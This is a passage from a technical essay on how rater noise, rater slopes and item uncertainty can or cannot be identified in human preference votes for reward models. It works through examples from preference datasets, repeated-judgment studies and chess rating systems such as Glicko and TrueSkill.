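Even relative slopes are identifiable only if something connects the raters, such as shared comparisons or responses. Suppose every comparison gets one vote and involves two responses that appear nowhere else. If the better response is equally likely to be first or second, a rater with a slope of 3 picks the first response half the time, and so does a rater who clicks at random. This is because the average of σ(a × d) over gaps d that are symmetric around zero is 0.5 for every slope a. The votes therefore contain no information about the slope, and its posterior equals its prior.

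A reward model can connect raters through the text. It learns from everyone's votes what good responses look like, and the analyst then compares each rater's votts with its predictions. But the estimated slope then depends on how well the model generalises, so a careful rater whose prompts are unusual may look careless.

Two raters who each vote once on the same set of comparisons provide one useful number, the rate at which they agree. Suppose for simplicity that each comparison has a right answer and that the raters make mistakes independently. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, they agree on 66% of comparisons. Two raters who are each right 78% of the time also agree on about 66%, so the analyst can't tell whether one rater is better than the other.

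A third rater resolves this. Write c for twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, so that c is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. Twice the agreement rate of two raters, minus 1, equals the product of their values of c. Three raters give three such products, and

c₁² = (c₁c₂ × c₁c₃) / (c₂c₃)

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 66% of comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 74%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁c₂ is 0.32, c₁c₃ is 0.48 and c₂c₃ is 0.24, so c₁² is 0.32 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.64. If the raters do better than chance, c₁ is 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90% of the time.

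When separate groups of raters judge different comparisons, votes alone cannot distinguish a difference in the raters' slopes from a difference in the items, however large the groups are. The same problem arises with severity. Suppose one team compares responses from an old language model and another compares responses from a new one, and the new model's comparisons produce log-odds half as large. The second team may be less attentive, or the new model's responses may be closer in quality. Doubling that team's slopes and halving the quality gaps in its comparisons leaves every vote share unchanged, even with 20 raters on each comparison. Giving both teams some of the same comparisons would put their slopes and quality gaps on a common scale.

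Two raters may also be connected only through a chain of other raters. This is likely in a dataset such as HelpSteer2, where any two raters rarely worked on the same samples. The ratio of the two raters' slopes is then identifiable in principle but may be very uncertain. If each link in the chain determines the ratio of two slopes to within about 20%, nine links determine the ratio between the first and last raters' slopes only to within about 60%.

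### The clarity of one comparison

Adding raters can't separate a comparison's clarity from its gap, because clarity multiplies the gap for every rater. The close comparison and the hard one in the previous section's first table both have a product w × d of 0.85, and votes from a million raters with known slopes would determine only that product.

Collecting more responses to the same prompt doesn't help either. Three responses give three comparisons and so three log-odds, but the unknowns are three clarities and two independent gaps. Each extra response adds more comparisons, but each new comparison has its own clarity, so the unknowns always outnumber the measurements. Xing's example from the previous section had log-odds of 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 would fit just as well, with clarities of about 0.044,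 2 and 0.04. If clarity can take any positive value, any distances between the responses fit the votes as long as the order stays the same.

An analyst therefore has to add structure. They could assume that clarity depends on a few measurable features, such as response length, or give some raters more time or better tools. If the extra time or tools leave the gap unchanged, any rise in the share choosing the better response comes from greater clarity. Assuming a single clarity for each prompt is a partial solution, since it makes the relative gaps within a prompt identifiable but leaves each prompt with its own scale.

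### Two thresholds for each response

Reward models that give each response a mean and a standard deviation have the same kind of scale problem. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* for the Gaussian version, where a response's chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference in means divided by the combined standard deviation. If the means are 2 and 1 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, that ratio is 1 and the better response wins 84% of votes. If all four numbers are ten times larger, the share is still 84%. A standard deviation of 6 could therefore describe a response that divides people sharply or hardly at all, depending on the scale of the means. The zero point is also arbitrary, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

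The ambiguity is even greater when a prompt has few responses. Two responses have two means and two standard deviations, but comparing them yields only one vote share. Even after the analyst fixes the zero point and the scale, a prompt needs at least four responses, with every pair compared, to give as many vote shares as unknowns. With fewer responses, the network's estimates must also depend on the assumption that similar texts have similar means and standard deviations.

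Fang and colleagues propose asking about each response separately whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. This is like sorting responses into poor, acceptable and good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds, let z₁ and z₂ be the points where the cumulative normal distribution reaches those probabilities. The response's standard deviation s and mean μ are then

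s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 31%. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −0.5, so s is 2/1.5, or 1.33, and μ is 0.33. One threshold would fix only the ratio (μ − τ₁)/s, not μ and s separately.

The solution requires each response's quality to be normally distributed and all raters to use the same thresholds. Human raters probably would not, since they differ in severity and a strict rater in effect uses higher thresholds. Severity cancels in a pairwise vote, but not when people judge responses one at a time. If severity has a standard deviation of 1 across raters, it adds 1 to the estimated variance of every response, including those on which everyone's tastes agree.

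In a simulation, Fang and colleagues drew the threshold labels from the same quality distributions that produced the votes, and their method recovered both the means and the standard deviations. Their tests on real preference data are weaker evidence about human disagreement, because the threshold labels didn't come from people. The researchers scored every response with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

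The scale now depends on how Skywork or DeepSeek spaces its scores, and any bias in those scores enters the estimated means. The standard deviations also change meaning, because each response has one fixed score from a given source, which either exceeds a threshold or doesn't. A predicted probability of 84% therefore reflects how well the network can predict that score, not how people's opinions are split. If the network could predict the scores perfectly, the threshold labels would push s towards zero however much people disagreed.

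Adding threshold labels raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on MultiPref from 73% to between 78% and 82%. But models based on the threshold sources alone scored between 82% and 93% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, so much of the improvement may have come from copying a better judge rather than from solving the identification problem. Thresholds made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, whose accuracy was 88.2% without them and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them.

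### Averages over anonymous voters

As the Pell Grant example showed, votes can hide a response's average reward across the population. Both populations in this table would give A 70% of the vote, assuming a slope of 1 for everyone:

| Population | Average gap | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 80% prefer A by 1.95, and 20% prefer B by 10 | −0.44 | 23 |

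The average reward is higher for A in the united population and for B in the divided one. Doubling the strength of the minority's preference for B would hardly change the votes, because those people already choose B almost every time.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that this difficulty is general when votes are anonymous, meaning that the analyst can't tell which votes came from the same person or the same type of person. The earlier proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues covered two responses and two types of people who never make mistakes. The 2025 proof covers any number of responses and types, and any continuous preference model, including Bradley–Terry.

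They also prove that anonymous votes don't reveal how much the reward gap varies between people. The proof covers M-estimators, which choose the parameters with the lowest average loss over the data. These include maximum likelihood and the standard way of training a reward model.

Their remedy needs very little extra information: a record that links two votes by the same person. Let P be the share of people who vote for A, and let S be the probability that one person would vote for A in two separate judgments of the comparison. The variance of the gap is then approximately

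V = (S − P²) / σ′(d̄)²

where d̄ is the average gap and σ′ is the steepness of the logistic curve at that point. The numerator is the variance between raters from the 14-to-6 example, which was 0 in the small-gap world and 0.21 in the taste world. Nobody has to judge the same comparison twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict two votes by one person on different comparisons, then apply it to a pair of identical ones.

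The formula treats the logistic curve as a straight line near the average gap, so it is accurate only when people's gaps differ moderately. If half of a population has a gap of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the formula gives a variance of 0.246, close to the true 0.25. For the divided population in the table, it gives 2.2 instead of 23. Linking votes can show that the minority always prefers B, but not how strongly.

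Richer data can recover the average gap exactly. Suppose there are two equally common types of people, one preferring A by 3 and the other preferring B by 1, so the average gap is 1 in favor of A. A's vote share is 61%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of only 0.45. If the developer instead collects one vote from each type on every comparison and keeps only the unanimous results, both types vote for A 25.6% of the time and for B 3.5% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these two rates is 2, and dividing by the number of types gives the correct average of 1.

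This method discards 71% of the comparisons in the example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains an AI directly on the votes, without first fitting a reward model, must ignore split votes if it is to converge to the right answer. They suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which uses all the votes but requires the developer to know everyone's type.

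All these results also depend on every rater having the same slope. In this framework, a rater who clicks at random has gaps of zero, and a very consistent rater has large gaps. If raters differ in carefulness, an "average reward" gives careful raters' preferences more weight than equally strong preferences from careless raters.

### What response times add

How long a person takes to decide may indicate how strong their preference is, which the vote alone does not show. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that votes combined with response times can identify the population's average gap, even if every voter is anonymous and votes only once.

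Psychologists widely use the drift-diffusion model to describe choices between two options. In this model, evidence starts at zero and accumulates noisily at an average rate v, which equals the person's reward gap between A and B. The person chooses A when the total reaches a boundary b, or B when it reaches −b. The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), so 2b acts as the rater's slope, and choices alone identify only the product of b and v.

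The time is different. The average time to a decision in this model is

(b/v) × tanh(bv)

A rater with a slope of 1 facing a gap of 1 has a boundary of 0.5 and takes 0.23 units of time on average. A rater with a slope of 0.5 facing a gap of 2 has a boundary of 0.25 and takes 0.058 units on average. Both pick A 73% of the time, but the first takes four times as long.

To estimate the average gap, Echenique and colleagues count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1, multiply each vote by a weight that depends on its response time, and average the results. If the boundary is 1, a vote after 0.1 units of time gets a weight of about 9, a vote after 0.5 units gets about 1, and a vote after 2 units gets 0.004. The expected value of each person's weighted vote is that person's gap, so the average over people is the average gap. The boundary doesn't need to be known in advance, because it can be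 estimated from how often very fast responses occur. These responses are rarer when the boundary is farther away.

The result requires everyone to have the same boundary, so in the terms used here, raters can differ in their preferences but not in their slopes. Echenique and colleagues show that if boundaries vary, their estimate of the boundary tends towards the lowest in the population, not the average. The weights are sensitive to this error. If the estimated boundary is 0.5 when a voter's true boundary is 1, a vote after 0.5 units of time gets a weight of 0.008 instead of 1.

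Careless raters are a particular problem because someone who clicks immediately without reading looks like a person with a very low boundary. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as people using the same interface or doing the same task. This would help only if carefulness differs mainly between groups.

The original boundary estimate also fails when there is a fixed delay, such as reading time, before the decision begins. Echenique and colleagues provide a corrected estimate for fixed delays but leave random or varying ones to future work. For long AI responses, reading may take much longer than deciding, and people read at different speeds. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that response times are noisy and depend on both the annotator's speed and the complexity of the task. They therefore use only the order of response times within groups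 of similar votes, such as those from one rater, which discards the exact scale that Echenique and colleagues need.

Evidence from real choices is encouraging but limited. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 decisions by 98 people who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and tested whether anonymous samples of the decisions could recover the direction of that average. With 5,000 decisions, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was about 0.998 with response times and 0.994 without them, so there was little room for improvement. Choosing between two sums of money is also much simpler than comparing two essays, and standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

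### Where the prior decides

A Bayesian model gives a posterior for every unknown quantity, including those the votes can't identify. Where the votes can't separate rater noise from item uncertainty, the prior determines how much the model attributes to each.

Suppose unlimited votes have fixed the product of a rater's slope and a comparison's gap at 2. One analyst thinks raters are much alike, so she gives the logarithms of the slope and the gap normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, respectively. She estimates the gap at 1.99, with a 95% posterior interval from 1.63 to 2.41. A colleague who thinks comparisons are much alike swaps the two standard deviations and estimates the gap at 1.01, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.22. The intervals don't overlap, although both analysts used the same votes, and more votes won't widen them or bring them together.

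The first analyst's posterior for the gap is ten times narrower than its prior, but that precision came from the narrow prior on the slope. The votes fixed only the product of the gap and the slope. The analyst can't detect this from the gap's posterior alone, but can from the slope's posterior, which is almost identical to its prior.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for personalised models. The method uses one person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to each of several quality scores, with the weights adding up to 1. Summaries of radiology reports have 29 scores, so the weights can vary in 28 independent directions. Votes are informative only about directions in which the compared outputs differ, so ten comparisons can inform at most ten of the 28. Given the informed part of the weights, the rest has exactly the distribution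 that the prior implies.

Suppose that in every comparison a person makes, the difference in accuracy equals the difference in completeness. The person's choices can show the combined weight of the two scores but not how the person divides it between them. If the combined weight is 0.1, the weight on accuracy must lie between 0 and 0.1. That interval is narrow, but it still allows for the person to care only about accuracy or only about completeness.

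In simulations by Shen and colleagues, intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But they drew the simulated people's true weights from the same prior the method used, so the test couldn't detect a wrong prior. They also measured the weights divided by a temperature that represents the randomness of the person's choices. The weights and temperature affect the probability of a vote only through this ratio, just as slope and gap affect it only through their product.

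An analyst can look for this problem by refitting the model with a different but equally reasonable prior. In the example with a product of 2, the estimated gap would fall by half, while the predicted vote share would stay at 88%. Both fits would predict new votes of the same kind equally well, so checking predictions against those votes would not distinguish them.

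## Measuring rater noise with repeated judgments

If a rater picks A on Monday and B on Thursday from the same two responses, the comparison hasn't changed and the rater's tastes probably haven't either, so the switch is occasion noise. When two raters disagree, the cause may be occasion noise or a lasting difference in taste or care. Comparing how often raters agree with themselves and with each other shows how much of the disagreement between raters is occasion noise, and it doesn't depend on a prior.

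### Self-agreement and cross-agreement

For one comparison, let p be a rater's chance of choosing A on any given occasion. It varies across raters, with mean m and variance V. A rater who judges the comparison twice chooses A both times with probability p² and B both times with probability (1 − p)². The average of p² across raters is m² + V, so the average chance of giving the same answer twice is

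self-agreement = 1 − 2m + 2m² + 2V

Two different raters both choose A with probability m² and both choose B with probability (1 − m)², so

cross-agreement = 1 − 2m + 2m²

Subtracting one from the other leaves

self-agreement − cross-agreement = 2V

Suppose raters repeat their own choice 80% of the time and match another rater's choice 65% of the time. The total variance of a vote is then (1 − 0.65)/2 = 0.175. The raters' own inconsistency, or occasion noise, contributes (1 − 0.80)/2 = 0.10, which is 57% of the total. Lasting differences between raters contribute V = (0.80 − 0.65)/2 = 0.075, the other 43%. If the two agreement rates are averages over many comparisons, V is an average too.

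In the earlier example where 14 of 20 raters chose A, two different raters agree 58% of the time whatever the cause of the split. A rater who repeats the judgment would match their first answer 58% of the time if the gap between A and B is small, 70% on average if the same 60% of raters always guess, and 100% if the split is due to taste.

V measures how much raters differ but not why, since it rises when some raters habitually guess as well as when raters have different tastes. Self-agreement doesn't measure accuracy, since a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. The developer should also swap the positions of the two responses when a rater judges them again, because otherwise a rater who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

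### Memory and drift

The calculation assumes that raters neither remember their first answers nor change between sittings. Memory makes self-agreement too high. If raters in the example remember a quarter of their answers and repeat them, self-agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.85 and the estimate of V from 0.075 to 0.10, so some of the noise looks like lasting disagreement. Changes in the raters usually lower self-agreement. If their standards shift enough to lower it to 0.75, the estimate of V falls to 0.05.

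A longer wait between repeated judgments makes raters less likely to remember their first answers, but it also gives their judgments more time to drift. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, cite two studies that varied the wait, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, consistency fell as the wait grew, which could mean that people forgot their answers or that they changed their minds.

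Drift can even make the estimated variance negative. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored a set of texts for subjectivity a second time. The two raters' new scores correlated at 0.678, higher than either rater's new scores correlated with their own earlier ones. Some change in the scores was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen many of the texts for their large initial disagreements. Applying the same subtraction to these figures would suggest that raters differ less from each other than from their own earlier scores.

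An analyst can allow for a shift that affects the whole pool between sittings by comparing one rater's first vote with another rater's second vote. The shift then affects agreement between raters and raters' agreement with themselves equally. The difference between these two agreement rates is twice the covariance between raters' chances of choosing A in the two sittings, which reflects only the differences between raters that last from one sitting to the next.

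### How often people repeat their choices

Few researchers collect repeated judgments from the same rater. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) urged researchers to regularly monitor how often raters agree with themselves and with each other. But Abercrombie and colleagues found that only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported self-agreement.

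The largest retest of pairwise choices covered here is about kidney patients, not AI responses. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Six comparisons came up twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The analysis covered 52 people. On three easy comparisons, almost everyone agreed and people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. The other three divided the group:

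| Split between the patients | How often people made their usual choice | Self-agreement | Cross-agreement | Share of variance between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% to 37% | 86% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 56% |
| 53% to 47% | 86% | 0.81 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 72% to 28% | 88% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 58% |

Boerstler and colleagues report the first two columns, and the rest are calculated from those figures and the reported spread between people. The shares in the last column are a few percentage points too high because each person made at most 20 choices per comparison. Even so, somewhat more than half of the variance on these contested questions came from lasting differences between people.

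On the most evenly divided comparison, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they chose differently than usual and 9.1 seconds when they made their usual choice, so haste doesn't explain the remaining inconsistency. They were also less consistent when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients about equally, as expected when the reward gap is small. Careless raters had little influence because the researchers removed sessions with failed attention checks and dropped people who answered fewer than half of the questions.

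Abercrombie and colleagues found much less lasting disagreement. They asked 16 crowdworkers to label 50 texts for each of four tasks, and again two weeks later. Overall self-agreement was 74.2% and cross-agreement was 66.7%. For the offensive language task, which had two possible labels, the rates were 74.4% and 68.3%, so V is 0.03 and differences between raters account for only about a fifth of the variance. This is surprising because the researchers had chosen texts on which earlier raters disagreed. However, drift over the two weeks could have hidden some lasting differences.

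They also hoped to classify individual texts by the cause of disagreement. A text would be subjective if raters disagreed with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous if they also disagreed with themselves. Two experts read the texts and labelled each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels had no significant relationship with the agreement rates. The experts also often disagreed with each other, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. With 16 repeats per text, the standard error for self-agreement is about 0.11, which is too large to classify most individual texts.

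Expertise may reduce rater noise. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured how well annotators agreed with their own earlier labels of the social influence techniques used in a text. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, experts scored 0.514 and non-experts scored 0.394.

The available evidence on AI responses is recent and small in scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of these comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices.

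| First judgment | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Strong preferences should be more repeatable, since they suggest larger gaps, but the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points and could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a failure to repeat the preference, so a forced choice would probably have given a higher rate. The study can't measure V, because only the participant who asked a question judged its answers.

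AI judges fit the assumptions behind repeated judgments better than people do, because separate runs share no memory and the model stays the same. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three language models three times each with identical instructions. One test used 761 examples from MT-Bench, in which a judge decides which of two chatbots did better in a conversation. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the examples. On average, two of its runs therefore agreed on 61% to 74% of examples.

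Switching off random sampling makes an LLM judge give the same answer every time, but doesn't remove its errors. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had judges look for factual errors in summaries, Qwen 3's balanced accuracy was 79.4% in an average run with sampling, 79.2% without sampling, and 80.6% when they took the majority answer from three runs.

### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the ratings used in RLHF don't reflect genuine preferences. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms for similar items that the same person had scored, because neither dataset includes a planned retest. They report 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM, of which 136 (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

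This is only a rough measure of occasion noise. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the others, the scores may differ because one answer was better. A person may also score everything more harshly on some days than on others, and that difference would cancel out in a pairwise vote.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. This median probably comes from a different set of pairs than the much lower overall rate, which is based on 683 pairs. The paper's robustness checks use a pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, and a median of 56.4% fits that pool much better. A gap this large could also arise within a single set if most raters contributed only a pair or two and a few very consistent raters contributed many.

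The rate in the larger pool is also hard to interpret because it stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, although people should be more consistent about identical material. If the pool includes different answers to the same prompt, many of its "inconsistencies" are cases where someone liked one answer more than another. The 19.9% figure is therefore a better guide to how often people contradict themselves, though it has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

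The researchers then read 44 cases in which one person had given the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart. They assigned each case a cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
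| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the 57% with no real preference is a share of those cases, not of all ratings. The table also doesn't show how often people contradict themselves about identical responses, which would require counting the consistent repeats too. The researchers inferred the causes from the text. They put a greeting under "no real preference" largely because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about it.

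PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that ask for essentially the same thing in different words. Of the 281 pairs of scores raters gave them, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0. Wording seems to have had a general effect on that request, since the two versions averaged 79.6 and 64.7. Two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Those differences must come from individual reactions to the wording or from occasion noise, and one score per version isn't enough to tell which.

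In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. Raters reversed that order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the results because inconsistent raters see less harm. They measured each rater's inconsistency as a ratio, dividing the variance of the person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of random sets of that person's scores. Raters with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the rest, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

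This ratio doesn't come from repeated judgments, however. A strict rater who gives every privacy prompt a 90 will have a low ratio, while one who gives mild privacy prompts a 20 and serious ones a 90 will have a higher ratio and a lower average. Both might repeat their scores exactly next week. Some of the apparent link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore come from how the ratio is calculated.

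The same concern applies to filtering. The paper reports that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The simulations behind this claim repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The reported figure appears to combine these changes, which total 28 out of 150 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent half alone would flip 11.3%.

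Dropping a random half of the raters would probably flip some labels too, so even 11.3% may overstate the effect of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. If the raters with high ratios are lenient but stable, filtering them out would remove their point of view along with some noise.

Inconsistency also doesn't seem to be a fixed trait that a developer could screen for. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratios. Of the remaining variance, about 11% was between raters, 51% was between themes, and 37% was explained by neither.

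### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory extends this kind of breakdown to a whole rating design. In its simplest form, several raters score the same items, and

score = average + item effect + rater effect + rater-by-item effect + residual

When the items are AI responses, the item effect is how good raters in general find a response, and the rater effect is how harshly a rater scores overall. The rater-by-item effect is one rater's particular liking for one response, and it reflects differences in taste. The residual is occasion noise. An analyst estimates the variance of each part, then calculates how reliable the average scores would be with more raters or more items.

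If each rater scores each item only once, the pattern of scores depends only on the sum of the taste variance and the noise variance. A taste variance of 0.8 with a noise variance of 0.2 produces the same pattern as a taste variance of 0.2 with a noise variance of 0.8. If each rater scores each item twice, the analyst can separate the two variances by subtracting one score from the other, which cancels taste. The variance of that difference is twice the noise variance, so it is 0.4 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

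Sunkavalli's repeated scores allowed this separation for AI judges. PluriHarms and MultiPref don't allow it, because each rater judged each item only once.

Having too few raters causes a different problem, which adding more items can't solve. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well eight language models had summarised the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis. Each speaker scored every summary once, which gave 6,960 scores. Differences between raters accounted for 22.1% of the total variation, and differences between language models for 0.7%.

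The raters' average scores ranged from 2.86 to 4.35 on a five-point scale, but this severity doesn't distort the ranking, because everyone rated every model. The trouble is that they disagreed about which models were better. With R raters and S sentences, the reliability of the models' average scores is

G = V_m / (V_m + V_mr/R + V_ms/S + V_rest/(RS))

where V_m is the variance between models, V_mr measures how far raters disagree about the models, V_ms measures how far the models' relative quality changes from sentence to sentence, and V_rest is everything else. More sentences shrink the last two terms but leave V_mr/R unchanged. If V_mr is six times V_m, three raters can't push G above 0.33 even with unlimited sentences, while 24 raters could bring it close to 0.8.

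The emoji study was in nearly this position. Its G was 0.336, and Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that no number of sentences would raise it to the conventional standard of 0.8 with three raters. With 290 sentences, reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters. Even 27 may be too few, because the models' averages differed less than the raters' disagreements alone would typically produce, and there may be no real difference to detect. Yet a conventional test, which treated these three people as the only raters of interest, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. Removing one rater changed the winner in two of the three cases.

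Much of the raters' disagreement about models probably reflects stable habits, since each rater judged each model on 290 sentences. One rater gave about a third of a point more for every extra emoji, while another showed no clear preference for longer summaries. Reactions to individual summaries are harder to interpret because nobody scored the same summary twice, so the residual combines a rater's real liking for a particular summary with noise.

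A modest number of repeats would separate rater noise from item uncertainty. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. If a rater's true self-agreement is 0.80, 20 repeats measure it with a standard error of 0.09. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes contracts that depend on how often raters repeat their own answers, but an estimate this imprecise is a weak basis for judging an individual. With 100 such raters, the 2,000 repeats would measure the pool's self-agreement to within about 0.02.

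## Raters and standards that change over time

Retests usually happen within days or weeks, but a developer may collect preference votes for a year or more. In that time raters learn the job, tire of it, leave or receive new instructions, so a single slope may not describe a rater's work at any point. Chess players also improve and decline, so chess rating systems let a player's skill change between games.

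### Ratings that go stale

Under Elo's system, as Kaloumenos (2012), in *A brief comparison guide between the ELO and the Glicko rating systems*, points out, a rating counts as reliable however long the player has been inactive. Glicko instead widens the rating deviation, RD, of anyone who stops playing. After t rating periods without a game,

new RD = √(RD² + c²t)

with a maximum of 350, the deviation of a newcomer. Suppose the organisers decide that a player with an RD of 50 should count as a newcomer after 100 idle periods. Then c² is (350² − 50²)/100 = 1,200, and c is 34.6. The RD rises to 61 after one idle period, 120 after ten and 350 after 100, while the rating itself stays the same.

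When a player's rating deviation (RD) is larger, the next result changes their rating more. A player with an RD of 50 gains 7 points for beating an equally rated opponent whose RD is 30. After 25 idle periods, the player's RD is 180, and the same win adds 74 points.

The formula assumes that skill follows a random walk, changing in small, independent, normally distributed steps. The steps' variances add up, so the deviation grows with the square root of time. TrueSkill makes the same assumption but adds a fixed amount to the variance of each player's skill before every game. In Glicko-Boost, Glickman later replaced the constant c² with a formula that depends on the player's rating and current RD.

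For an active player, drift eventually adds as much uncertainty as games remove. With c at 34.6 and ten games per period against equal opponents, the RD settles at about 57. Each result then moves the rating as much as it would in an Elo system with K at about 19. Elo's constant K therefore reflects an implicit assumption about how fast players change. Ingram (2021), in *How to extend Elo*, derives this connection from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements.

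### Filtering and smoothing

Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill are filters, which estimate a player's present skill from the results so far. Duffield and colleagues contrast filtering with smoothing, which estimates past skills from the whole record, including later results.

Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2008) note in *TrueSkill Through Time* that if A beats B, and B later turns out to be very strong, ordinary TrueSkill never goes back to raise its estimate of A. Their version passes forwards and backwards through the record until the estimates stop changing. They applied it to 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006.

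Bobby Fischer's career shows the difference between filtering and smoothing. He won the world title in 1972, then stopped playing until a rematch in 1992. The chess record fits best when skill drifts with a standard deviation of 60 points a year. If his skill in 1972 were known exactly, the standard deviation of a filter's estimate would grow to 190 points after ten years and 268 after twenty. If the rematch also revealed his exact skill in 1992, the standard deviation of the smoothed estimate would peak at 134 points in 1982 and then shrink.

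Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* uses nearly the same model, with a separate rating for each day. It describes another weakness of filters. If two newcomers play only each other, a filter can estimate which is stronger but not how either compares with everyone else. When one of them later plays established players, the filter revises that player's rating but not the other's. Refitting the model to the whole record corrects both ratings.

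Coulom tested several methods on 2.3 million games of Go from a server that matches players of similar strength:

| Method | Skill can change | Refits earlier results | Winners predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | Yes | No | 55.1% |
| TrueSkill | Yes | No | 55.5% |
| Bayeselo | No | Yes | 55.7% |
| Whole-History Rating | Yes | Yes | 55.8% |

The differences are small, and refitting mattered at least as much as modelling drift. Bayeselo beat TrueSkill even though it gives each player one fixed skill. Coulom suggests that experienced players, whose skill changes slowly, outweighed the fast-improving beginners. All the methods predicted each game from earlier games only, so better estimates of past skill also improved estimates of current skill.

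Smoothing suits a finished preference dataset, because the developer can use a rater's September votes to decide how much weight to give their March votes. The extra computation also matters little when the developer fits the model once. A developer deciding which raters should work today needs a filter, since later votes don't exist yet.

### A random walk for each rater

To apply this to raters, an analyst can divide the record into periods and let the logarithm of each rater's slope follow a random walk:

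ln a_{j,t} = ln a_{j,t−1} + e

P(rater j prefers A in period t) = σ(a_{j,t} d)

Here e is a normally distributed step with mean 0 and standard deviation ω. Using the logarithm keeps the slope positive and makes a halving as likely as a doubling. With ω at 0.1 per week, a slope that starts at 1 has a 95% range of about 0.38 to 2.7 after 25 weeks. If some raters might start reversing their answers, the slope itself should follow the random walk, instead of its logarithm, so that it can become negative.

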